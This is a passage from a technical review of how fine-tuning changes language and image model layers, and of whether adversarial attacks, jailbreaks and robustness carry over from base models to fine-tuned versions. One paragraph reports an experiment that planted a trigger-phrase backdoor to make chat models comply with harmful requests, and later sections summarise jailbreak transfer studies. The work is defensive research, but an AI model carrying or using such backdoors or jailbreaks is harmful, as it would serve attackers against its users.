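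Similarly, a statistical test that finds no significant change does not show stability. Ciaperoni and colleagues treated a change of more than 10 percentage points in urgent-care recommendations as a shift in behaviour. For their control model, which was trained on correct advice, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a change well above their threshold. To support a claim of stability, the whole interval has to lie within the threshold.

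### How to test a claim that a layer is unchanged

These results suggest a procedure in which each step rules out a different mistake.

1. Before measuring anything, write down the layer, the kind of inputs, the intended use and the largest acceptable loss, such as two percentage points of probe accuracy. This prevents a choice of threshold that happens to suit the results.

2. Give both models exactly the same tokens. Include ordinary text, examples like the fine-tuning data, and any rare inputs that the intended use depends on. Identical tokens rule out formatting as the cause of a difference, and varied inputs rule out stability that exists only on irrelevant text.

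3. Compare the activations token by token, and report the worst few percent as well as the average. Measure the shift in the average activation separately, then repeat the comparison after removing that average and the largest shared components. This rules out changes that averaging, centring or one dominant direction would conceal.

4. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, and once more on neutral data of the same kind. The seeds show whether the result was an accident of one run. The neutral run shows whether a change comes from the particular lesson or from any training on similar text. Shuffling the inputs gives the score's chance level.

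5. Compare sparse features using a dictionary that fits both models, and report its reconstruction error on each. Add a random change of the same size to the base model's activations for comparison. This step can find a few features that have changed role, and its controls rule out a bad fit or an oversensitive encoder as the explanation.

6. Apply the old probe without retraining it, then train a new one on the fine-tuned model. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the information has moved or changed direction. If both fail, it is no longer there in a form that a linear probe can read.

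7. Exchange activations between the models in both directions and measure the behaviour in question. This rules out a functional change that the probes and scores missed, and it also identifies differences that have no effect on that behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues put the original model's activations into the harmful model at the third-to-last layer, and urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points. The reverse exchange lowered them by 18.3 points in the original model. Exchanging activations at the third layer had no significant effect.

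8. Test enough inputs to support the claim. If two models agree on all 300 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 inputs without a single disagreement. Even that covers only inputs like the ones in the sample, and someone attacking the model will look for inputs that aren't.

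## Freezing, swapping and removing layers to test what can be reused

Similarity scores measure how fine-tuning changed a layer. To find out whether the layer can be reused, researchers have to test what happens under other conditions. They freeze the layer's weights, delete the layer, swap it with its counterpart in another model, or train it while keeping the rest of the network frozen. A good result means something different in each test.

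| Intervention | What good performance afterwards shows |
|---|---|
| Freeze a layer during training | The other layers can learn the task around the old one |
| Delete a layer after training | The finished model doesn't need the layer for this task |
| Swap a layer between two trained models | The two versions are interchangeable on the tests used |
| Train only one group of layers | Changing that group is enough to learn the task |

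### Training only the layers above a cut

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze the word embeddings and the lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa, then trained the rest on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Because they froze the embeddings too, the frozen layers' activations could not change. These are the results for the 12-layer BERT, averaged over five runs:

| Task | All 12 layers trained | Last 3 trained | Only the output step trained |
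|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 |

Freezing nine layers lowered scores by less than one point on sentence similarity but by almost 11 on grammaticality. Lee and colleagues concluded that training about a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of full quality, though they excluded CoLA, the grammaticality task, as an outlier. The 90% threshold is low, since BERT reaches it on SST-2 and MRPC with none of its 12 layers trained. However, the researchers reused the learning rates that worked best for full training, which may have put the partly frozen models at a disadvantage. The 24-layer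 versions of both models even did slightly better on SST-2 with 12 to 16 layers frozen than with none frozen.

In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024), Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues tried several ways of removing layers on a single task, judging whether Yelp reviews are positive.

| BERT layers trained | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.87% | 2.13% |
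| 8 to 12 | 97.47% | 2.53% |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43% | 2.57% |
| 10 to 12 | 97.19% | 2.81% |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70% | 3.30% |
| 12 only | 93.11% | 6.89% |

Freezing the first eight layers increases errors by about a fifth, while freezing 11 layers more than triples them. Gao and colleagues had suggested dividing the model after layer 8 because, in a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp, the layers from 9 onwards looked clearly different from the earlier ones. BERT showed no such break before fine-tuning, so a developer using this method would have to train the whole model once to find out where to divide it.

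For classification with small models, a developer can often reuse more than half of the network with a modest loss in performance. But these experiments always freeze layers from the bottom up, so they provide no evidence that the middle layers are better to reuse than the early ones, and they don't show what happens when frozen layers sit between trained ones.

### Deleting layers from a finished model

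Phang and colleagues in effect deleted the late layers by feeding an earlier layer's activation straight to the output step. On Yelp reviews, RoBERTa scored 96.1 with all 12 layers and 95.5 without the top four, with no retraining. ALBERT tolerated the loss of a larger share of its layers.

The deleted layers were among those whose activations differed most from the base model's. This can happen when earlier layers write the answer into the residual stream and later layers pass it on almost unaltered. The later layers' activations then all differ greatly from the base model's because they all contain the answer.

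The upper layers became unnecessary only because fine-tuning had changed the lower ones. Phang and colleagues also trained a new output step on the original model's activations at the same depths, and it did far worse than one trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

The researchers also skipped layers in fine-tuned RoBERTa models. Skipping any single layer often made almost no difference, except for the first, which some tasks needed badly. Skipping more than two neighbouring middle layers sharply reduced performance on MNLI and on RTE, a smaller inference task, while performance on SST-2 held up until three or four were skipped. If a model works about as well without a layer, it will probably also work with a slightly different version of that layer, so a successful swap of one layer is weak evidence that the two versions do the same thing.

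### Swapping blocks between base and fine-tuned models

Zhao and colleagues swapped whole blocks of layers between base models and their SFT versions. They measured the accuracy of OLMo2-13B, with the base model's output step, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report the same inverted U, with the highest accuracy from swapping middle layers, across other datasets and models, and suggest that the middle layers may hold the new knowledge from SFT without overwriting the old.

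The largest of these effects is three questions in a thousand, and the paper gives no error bars for the swaps. Even if the effects are real, they don't distinguish the middle layers from the rest of the network, because swapping the last layers, which changed the most, also did almost no harm. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effects to how little the two models differ. Swapping nearly identical blocks has almost no effect whatever they store, so the result can't show where knowledge is stored.

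A swap is easier to interpret as a share of the gap between the two models:

$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{\text{score after the swap} - \text{score of the receiving model}}{\text{score of the donor model} - \text{score of the receiving model}}$$

If both models score about the same before any swap, the denominator is close to zero and the test can't detect much. This may be the case for MMLU, since SFT mainly teaches a model to follow instructions. Zhou tested only the places where the two versions of a model chose different words, and found that swapping the late layers had large effects. The MMLU result therefore supports only the claim that blocks from OLMo2's base and SFT versions are nearly interchangeable for answering multiple-choice questions.

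### Training only the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues next divided each OLMo2 model into five equal segments and put LoRA adapters only in chosen segments, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. They tested the fine-tuned models on GSM8K math problems.

| Model | Segments trained, counting from the input | Accuracy | Accuracy with LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | Fifth | 0.135 | 0.19 |
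| OLMo2-7B | Second | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2-13B | Second, third and fourth | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo2-13B | First | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| OLMo2-32B | Second and third | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| OLMo2-32B | First | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The 7B model's gain of 9.5 percentage points is large enough to take seriously. However, the best choice of segments is different in each of the three larger models, and picking the best of several configurations after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate the advantage. The paper calls the 7B model's best segment "upper-middle", but it lies between 20% and 40% of the way from input to output. Larger models usually do better at mathematics, yet the 7B model's best score is higher than those of the 13B and 32B models, so the training settings may explain a good part of these numbers.

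In a finer division, Zhao and colleagues split OLMo2-13B into ten segments, trained them one at a time, and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first segment to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.450 for the seventh, 0.422 for the eighth and 0.382 for the last. They take this as support for a broad plateau from 20% to 80% of the depth. The plateau seems to end at about 60%, however, since the seventh segment did no better than the first and the eighth did worse. If the task was the usual choice between hateful and harmless, all of these scores are worse than guessing.

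One direct check on whether old knowledge survives is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). On IFEval, a test of following instructions, OLMo2-13B had a perplexity of 14.53 before training, 14.54 after training the third and fourth segments, and 14.70 after training all layers. Training the middle segments changed perplexity least, but the largest change was only about 1%. The third and fourth segments also weren't the ones that did best on GSM8K, and a model can stay close to its starting point by learning less.

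Even if better evidence showed that training works best when it changes the middle layers, that would not make them stable enough to reuse. Developers who trained that way would produce models whose middle layers differ from the base model's. The observation that the middle layers change little came from models trained in the ordinary way, so it may not apply to these models. Anyone hoping to use one monitor on many fine-tuned versions would have more reason to worry that it would fail.

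### A layer that changes little may still need to change

Some training methods freeze layers that are changing slowly. *AutoFreeze* (2021) describes a system that ranks layers by their rate of change during fine-tuning, measured by the size of their gradients, and freezes the slowest. This saves computation and also communication between machines that share the work. But freezing a layer once it has settled is different from freezing it at the start, because a layer may make a small, essential change in the first few hundred steps and then stop.

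How much a change matters depends on its size and on how sensitive the loss is to it. For small changes, the effect on the loss $L$ is roughly a sum over layers:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_l \langle \nabla_{W_l} L, \; \Delta W_l \rangle$$

Suppose one layer moves by 0.1 in a direction where the loss falls by 10 per unit, and another moves by 1 in a direction where it falls by 0.5 per unit. The first layer contributes twice as much to the improvement, although it moved only a tenth as far. We still can't tell from this whether freezing the first layer would do harm, because the other layers might learn to compensate.

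Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, continued training a 22-layer French model on biomedical text. The model normally learns by predicting masked words, and one version did this throughout. Another version predicted the next word for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked words for another billion. It averaged 61.6 on eight biomedical tasks, compared with 58.9 for the version that only predicted masked words.

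The researchers then repeated the second recipe with some layers frozen during the next-word phase. Freezing layers 0 to 7 reduced the average to 59.3, which removed most of the gain. Freezing layers 8 to 14 had little effect, leaving the average at 61.2, even though both training recipes changed the middle layers heavily when they weren't frozen. Other layers presumably compensated for the frozen ones.

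A swap experiment on the finished models gave a different answer. On DiaMED, a task with French clinical cases, the masked-word model scored 32.8 and the model with the next-word phase 39.9. Touchent and de la Clergerie copied blocks of layers from the better model into the worse one:

| Layers copied | Score | Share of the gap transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 31.9 | −12% |
| 8 to 14 | 35.3 | 35% |
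| 15 to 21 | 32.4 | −6% |

A failed swap doesn't show that a layer's change was useless. The early layers seemed to contribute nothing to the improvement when swapped, but the later layers had adapted to them during training and weren't transplanted with them. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in much the same way in Yosinski and colleagues' image networks. The swap results come from one task and three random seeds, and the freezing results from one model, so the exact boundaries between layers may not hold for other models or tasks.

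### How edge attribution patching finds important components

Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to identify the layers that matter most to a task. This method estimates what would happen if each connection inside the model carried the wrong information. The layers that mattered most were often not the ones that changed most.

1. Treat the model as a network of components: the word embeddings, each attention head, each MLP and the final output. Draw a connection from every component to each later one that receives its output.

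2. Prepare two versions of each input, the original $x$ and a corrupted copy $x'$ without the crucial information. For sentiment, the researchers masked the words that expressed it. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked every English word.

3. Choose a number $L$ that measures how well the model does. Here it was the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one, added up over the words for longer answers.

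4. Run the model on both inputs and save what every component sends to the others. For each connection from $u$ to $v$, compute $\Delta_{u \to v}$, the difference between what $v$ receives from $u$ in the two runs.

5. On the original input, compute the gradient of $L$ at the input of each component $v$. This gives the direction in which a change at $v$ would affect the answer most.

6. Multiply the two, average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and ignore the sign:

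$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \, \langle \nabla_v L(x), \; \Delta_{u \to v}(x) \rangle \, \right|$$

7. Rank the connections by this score. Li and colleagues kept the top 400 and added up their scores in each layer.

Suppose an attention head sends an MLP the vector (3, 1) for a film review and (1, 1) for the masked copy, so the difference is (2, 0). If the gradient at the MLP is (0.5, −2), the score is |0.5 × 2 + (−2) × 0| = 1. The answer is most sensitive to the second entry, but that entry adds nothing to the score because masking the review didn't change it.

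This method is fast because one backward pass gives the gradients for every connection, while real patching would need a separate run for each. However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and removing every emotional word from a review may not be a small change.

Li and colleagues checked this by patching in the corrupted activations. Patching the top 400 connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, depending on model and task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 connections chosen at random. The ranking does identify important connections, though patching this many random ones is also severely damaging. For GPT-2 on translation, the difference between top-ranked and random connections was only 13 percentage points. The rankings also depended somewhat on the choice of mask. Replacing the mask symbol with an ordinary word gave rankings that correlated with the original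 ones at about 0.7.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers. On a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread evenly), importance scored 0.40 to 0.74, and changes in attention patterns were consistently more evenly spread. The paper calls the relation between change and importance weak but gives no correlation coefficient for it, so readers have to judge the strength of the mismatch partly from the graphs.

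In a further experiment, the researchers froze the components that two tasks shared and trained the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine cases, performance on the other task was better than after full fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. For example, a model trained on sentiment forgot less about answering questions. This is evidence that freezing shared components can protect an old skill. A comparison run with equally many random components frozen would make the evidence stronger, since training fewer weights may reduce forgetting anyway. Scores for the new task would also help, by showing how much freezing limited learning.

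### Predicting the critical layers from the base model

Putting the original layers back into a fine-tuned model can show which layers' changes matter, not just which layers the model uses. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) replaced five neighbouring layers at a time with the base model's versions and measured how much the loss on the new task increased. They call layers critical if replacing them caused the largest increase.

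They did this for five chat or instruction-following models, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets. For a given model, the ranking of layers was similar from one dataset to another, with average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. This suggested that the pattern came from the base model and might be visible before any fine-tuning. The researchers looked for it by comparing each layer of the base model with its neighbours:

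$$\delta^l = \frac{1}{2k} \sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j \neq 0}}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}\left(X^{(l)}, X^{(l+j)}\right)$$

With $k = 2$, $\delta^l$ is a layer's average similarity to the two layers before it and the two after. A low value means the network reorganises its activations sharply at that layer, and these layers turned out to be the critical ones. The correlation between $\delta^l$ and the increase in loss was negative in all 25 combinations, from −0.51 to −0.97. In the original Llama-2-7B, trained only to predict text, it was between −0.31 and 0.15, so $\delta^l$ predicts the critical layers in models that have already had instruction training but largely fails to in one that hasn't.

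These correlations are probably less certain than they look. Neighbouring groups share most of their layers, which smooths both curves, and a 32-layer model has only about six non-overlapping groups of five. When the researchers used groups of three layers instead, the correlations for Llama-2-7B-Chat on two datasets weakened from about −0.84 to between −0.64 and −0.70.

Where fine-tuning changes a network matters to anyone hoping to reuse its middle layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the sharpest reorganisation lies between layers 8 and 14 of 32, and restoring the middle layers to their earlier versions raises the loss most. Zhao and colleagues' best segment in OLMo2-7B covers a similar range, 20% to 40% of the depth. These are different models, though, and the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks different again. Still, a layer can keep a high similarity score through fine-tuning and yet raise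 the loss most when its old version is restored.

To see what the critical layers contain, Liu and colleagues also removed directions from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At layer 12, they removed the direction along which activations varied most, then compared the model's answers to science questions with its original answers. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of answers, but 62% gained or lost stock phrases such as an introductory sentence. Removing the top three directions made the model explain why each option was right or wrong. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 had no effect on the answers. So the form of an answer depends at least partly on this network's middle layers, which makes it harder to assign knowledge to the middle layers and wording to the last ones.

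The researchers then tested the prediction in training. Updating only the five layers with the lowest $\delta^l$ reduced the loss faster over the first 50 steps than updating the five with the highest, and nearly matched training the whole model. Freezing the same five layers made it harder to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 107 harmful instructions, half of them paired with the phrase and a harmful answer, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the attack worked.

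| Model | No layers frozen | Five least critical frozen | Five most critical frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing any five layers helped, and freezing the critical ones helped more. The obvious explanation is that these layers are where the model learns fastest, so freezing them slows all learning, wanted or not. After a single pass through 107 examples, slower learning would look the same as protection. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the partly frozen models learned a harmless task, which would separate the two. (Freezing layers to preserve refusal raises further problems, discussed later.)

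### When fine-tuning damages useful features

Freezing most of a trained network can make it more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image models with training only the output layer and freezing the rest. On new images similar to the training data, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 85% against 83% on average. On different kinds of images, such as sketches when the training data had photographs, it was less accurate, at 59% against 66%.

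Their explanation uses a two-dimensional example. Suppose the right answer for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained model computes a feature $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ and multiplies it by an output weight $v$, with $b_1$, $b_2$ and $v$ all starting at 1. The feature is already perfect and the model only needs to double $v$, but every training example has $x_2 = 0$.

Training only the output weight gives $v = 2$, which makes the model right for every input. Full fine-tuning adjusts $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2, so both end at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The training data doesn't affect $b_2$, so it stays at 1. The fully fine-tuned model therefore gives the right answer, 2, for the input (1, 0), but gives 1.41 for (0, 1), where the right answer is also 2.

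The mistake occurs on the input whose feature did not change. The output weight adapted to a feature that grew along one direction, so it no longer suits the direction that stayed the same. The network may therefore fail on unusual inputs even if a layer gives exactly its old activations for them, because the layers above it have changed.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks and showed that stopping training early doesn't avoid it. They recommend training the output step first and then the whole network. In the example, training the output step first gives $v = 2$ and leaves no error, so further training changes nothing. In their experiments, this order beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar kinds of images and 10 on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The argument depends on the original features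 being good and the new inputs being very different. With features from an older and weaker training method, or with test images close to the training set, ordinary fine-tuning could do better than training the output step alone.

Later results on language models fit that condition fairly well. Li and colleagues protected components that a second task already used, and performance on that task improved. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze the early layers of a model that had seen only general French text, and lost most of the benefit of biomedical training. They suggest that those layers needed to learn medical features they lacked. Their recipe helped an English model much less, by 0.3 to 0.8 points instead of 2.8, and they think this is because its original training data probably included biomedical papers. If so, freezing the English model's early layers should hurt its performance very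 little, but they ran the freezing experiments only in French.

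## Whether attacks built on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions

An attacker who finds a weakness in a public base model may be able to exploit it in private models fine-tuned from that base, without knowing their weights, training data or purpose. The same weakness could therefore affect every product built on the base model.

Most of the evidence comes from image models, where an adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model get it wrong. Examples prepared on a base model usually work on its fine-tuned versions too, often well enough to make those versions useless. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, found that weaknesses in CLIP and other widely used vision models carried over to tasks other than image classification, including captioning, image search,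 outlining objects and estimating depth.

### Which layers pass on a weakness

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, focused on early layers because they expected the weaknesses there to survive fine-tuning. In the three image networks they studied, fine-tuning changed the weights less in layers closer to the input. For each base model, they made one faint pattern to add to every image, then tested it on versions fine-tuned for ten datasets. With the pattern added, the fine-tuned models got an average of 72% of images wrong for one base model, 78% for another and 95% for the third, a vision transformer.

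They also divided each network into five blocks and compared patterns aimed at different blocks. Patterns aimed at the lowest block caused the most errors in the fine-tuned models, but on the base model, patterns aimed at the middle blocks did. An attacker who tested only on the base model would therefore have picked the wrong blocks for attacking the fine-tuned models.

The error rates behind these averages vary widely. For the base model with the 72% average, they ranged from 11% to 95% depending on the dataset. The figures also come from the best of four versions of each pattern, and an attacker with no access to the fine-tuned model couldn't know which version would work best.

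The measure is also loose, because it counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without the attack. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 90%, so a score near 90% means the model is doing no better than guessing, not that the attacker controls its answers. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

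The layers most vulnerable to transferred attacks are early in some models and later in others. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared three 12-layer vision transformers with different original training. MAE had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, DINO had learned by comparing unlabelled images, and AugReg had learned from labelled ones. Attacks transferred best when they targeted layers 1 to 3 in MAE, 7 to 9 in DINO, and 11 and 12 in AugReg.

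The researchers ranked the layers by how far a small change to the image could move the base model's activations. They tested whether this ranking predicts attack transfer only on versions fine-tuned for one dataset, where larger movements went with more errors.

Comparing several attacks on the fully fine-tuned models gives further support. These are average error rates over the ten datasets:

| Base model | Ban and Dong's early-layer attack | Older attack aimed at layer 8 | Attack by Zheng and colleagues |
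|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.7% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| DINO | 23.0% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| AugReg | 34.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |

Ban and Dong's early-layer attack worked very well on models derived from MAE but poorly on the others. Part of the gap between the columns comes from their using one pattern for all images, while the other two attacks adapted to each image, rather than from the choice of layers. But that can't explain why their attack did so much better on MAE than on DINO or AugReg. The type of network may matter as well as its training. Two of the networks in which Ban and Dong found the lowest layers most transferable had learned by comparing images, much as DINO had, but they weren't transformers.

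The AugReg result is surprising because fine-tuning usually changes the last layers most. One possible explanation is that a change to an image must pass through all the earlier layers to reach a late one. An attack aimed at layer 12 may therefore depend largely on processing in earlier layers that fine-tuning barely changed. Whatever the reason, a layer's stability under fine-tuning does not reliably predict whether the fine-tuned model will inherit its weaknesses.

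### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

Zheng and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with two cheaper methods that leave the original weights fixed: LoRA and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules alongside the MLPs. They concluded that the cheaper methods pass on more weakness because they change the base model's features less. With their own attack, the average error rates were:

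| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Average | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

The difference of about two points between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes almost entirely from DINO, and two of the ten datasets account for about 90% of DINO's gap. For AugReg, the fully fine-tuned models did slightly worse under attack than the LoRA models.

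Differences between fine-tuning methods are hard to see, though, when nearly every answer is wrong. They are easier to see with Ban and Dong's weaker attack, which caused average error rates of 51% with full fine-tuning, 63% with LoRA and 67% with AdaptFormer. The conclusion is probably right on average, but a developer can't assume it holds for a particular base model and task.

Attacks built on a base model may work less well on its fine-tuned versions when the model is larger. Across four datasets, the error rate was 93% for a small AugReg model and 75% for a large one. The trend between these sizes is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of results for what appears to be the same medium-sized model.

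### Later tests on video and language models

More recent work has found the same problem in video models. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) altered videos using only VideoMAE, a public video model, and tested them on four systems that detect actions in long recordings. Three used VideoMAE with its weights frozen, and their detection scores fell from about 50 out of 100 to below 1. The fourth, AdaTAD, used a fine-tuned version, and its score fell from 53 to 3.

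The gap was clearer under a simpler attack, which left the frozen systems with scores of about 7 or 8 and AdaTAD with 21. Fine-tuning seems to have given AdaTAD some protection, but it also has a different design, so the gap may not be due to fine-tuning alone.

Lu and colleagues also tested Video-LLaVA, which answers questions about videos and includes a public video encoder. Here they counted only questions the model had originally answered correctly, which is a fairer measure than the total error rate. The attack made 42% of those answers wrong on average over 20 tasks. Among the ten tasks with separate results, the figure ranged from 20% to 79%, so the weakness inherited from the encoder affected some tasks much more than others.

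For chatbots, the usual concern is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks discovered on a base model transfer to its fine-tuned versions better than jailbreaks discovered on unrelated models. The base models had already been trained to refuse such requests, and their hidden states contain information about which jailbreaks will transfer.

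More generally, the similarity of two models also predicts how well attacks transfer between them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 380 pairs of language models and found no highly similar pair with weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Activations taken 80% of the way through the models gave the best predictions. The pairs came from three families of released models and weren't chosen to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions.

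### Why similar activations don't settle the question

A high similarity score makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An attack depends on how a model responds when its input changes, but researchers normally compute similarity on unaltered inputs.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every ordinary input. A layer in the base model outputs $x_1 + 10x_2$, and fine-tuning changes this to $x_1$. The two layers give identical activations on ordinary inputs, so every similarity score computed on those inputs is perfect. Raising $x_2$ to 0.1 changes the base model's activation by 1 but has no effect on the fine-tuned model's. An attack that relies on this change would work only on the base model.

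In a deep network, small differences of this kind can build up. Let $J_i$ describe how layer $i$ responds to a small change in its input, and let $H_i$ be the amount by which fine-tuning alters that response. The whole network's response is the product over its $m$ layers:

$$\text{base: } J_m \cdots J_2 J_1 \qquad \text{fine-tuned: } (J_m + H_m) \cdots (J_2 + H_2)(J_1 + H_1)$$

If fine-tuning made each of 24 layers 5% more sensitive in the same direction, the whole network would become about 3.2 times as sensitive, since $1.05^{24} \approx 3.2$. More often, fine-tuning would also shift which small changes to the input affect the network most. Lu and colleagues use a formula of this kind to explain why attacks built on a base model are weaker against its fine-tuned versions. The formula identifies a cause but doesn't predict how much weaker the attacks become, and the group's own attack remained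 very damaging.

Whether an attack works on the fine-tuned model also depends on its later layers. Even if an altered input changes an intermediate layer's activations identically in both models, the fine-tuned model may have a new output layer that doesn't respond to that change.

Nor do two models need similar activations to share a weakness. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this with a simple pair of networks. One computes activations $\phi(x)$ and combines them using output weights $w$. The other transforms the activations with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its output weights to compensate:

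$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

If two networks give the same output for every input, any input that fools one also fools the other. Their activations can still score as dissimilar, because a rotation can reduce their cosine similarity to zero and uneven stretching can lower their CKA.

Similarity matters much more for changes made directly to a layer's activations. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 768 dimensions, a change designed to have the greatest effect on one network has, on average, only about 3% as much effect on the other, and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten image classifiers trained from different random starts. Altered images transferred well between them, but altered activations mostly didn't, except occasionally at the first layer. A fine-tuned model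 starts with its base model's coordinates, so changes designed for the base model should usually transfer better than they would under a random rotation.

### Robustness can be inherited too

A developer can make a base model more robust by including adversarial examples in its training, and some of that robustness can survive adaptation to a new task. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, derived a condition under which it does. Let $g(x)$ be the activation just before the output layer, $W_j$ the output weights for class $j$, and $f_j(x)$ the score for that class. If the model chooses class $y$ for an image $x$, a change $\delta$ can't alter its choice as long as

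$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

For example, suppose there are two classes, the chosen one scores 3 points higher, and the difference between their output weights has length 2. The activation can then move by up to 1.5 without changing the answer.

The result assumes a linear output layer, and the inequality has to hold for every change the attacker is allowed to make. The inequality uses the fine-tuned model's activations, so a developer can check it with the base model's activations only if everything below the output layer stays frozen. A related bound on the increase in the loss makes further assumptions, including that the loss can't change too abruptly as the scores change.

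The condition is also stricter than necessary. In one test it held for only 13% of images, although the model withstood attacks on 42%. Even for those 13%, robustness isn't strictly guaranteed, because Nern and colleagues used a search to estimate how far the activations can move, and a search can underestimate this distance.

They then compared training only the output layer with full fine-tuning, starting from two robustly trained base models. Each entry gives accuracy on ordinary images, followed by accuracy under attack:

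| Base model trained on | New task | Only output layer trained | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5%, 56.8% | 90.1%, 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% | 95.7%, 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% |

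With the CIFAR-100 model, freezing everything below the output layer preserved far more robustness than full fine-tuning, but ordinary accuracy was considerably lower. With the ImageNet model, full fine-tuning gave better robustness and accuracy, though only slightly better on Intel Image, a set of scene photographs.

The likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST contain tiny images, which the researchers had to enlarge for a model trained on normal photographs. Small changes to the enlarged images moved the frozen model's activations 12 to 42 times as far as small changes to ImageNet images did. The robustness the model had learned on photographs didn't extend to these very different images.

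In these tests the attacks targeted the finished model directly. Zheng and colleagues separately tested attacks prepared on the base model, which are easier to resist. Changing more of the network again helped. When they started from a robustly trained ImageNet model, error rates under attack fell below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA, compared with more than 90% for ordinary base models.

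A developer whose base model isn't robust can add adversarial examples during fine-tuning, but this often makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite an earlier defence that raised accuracy under attack from 36% to 62% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82% to 69%. Their own method avoids most of this loss by combining two public models, both retrained on adversarial examples, with another network trained only on the developer's own ordinary images. It protects ordinary accuracy partly by relying less on the public models.

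### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

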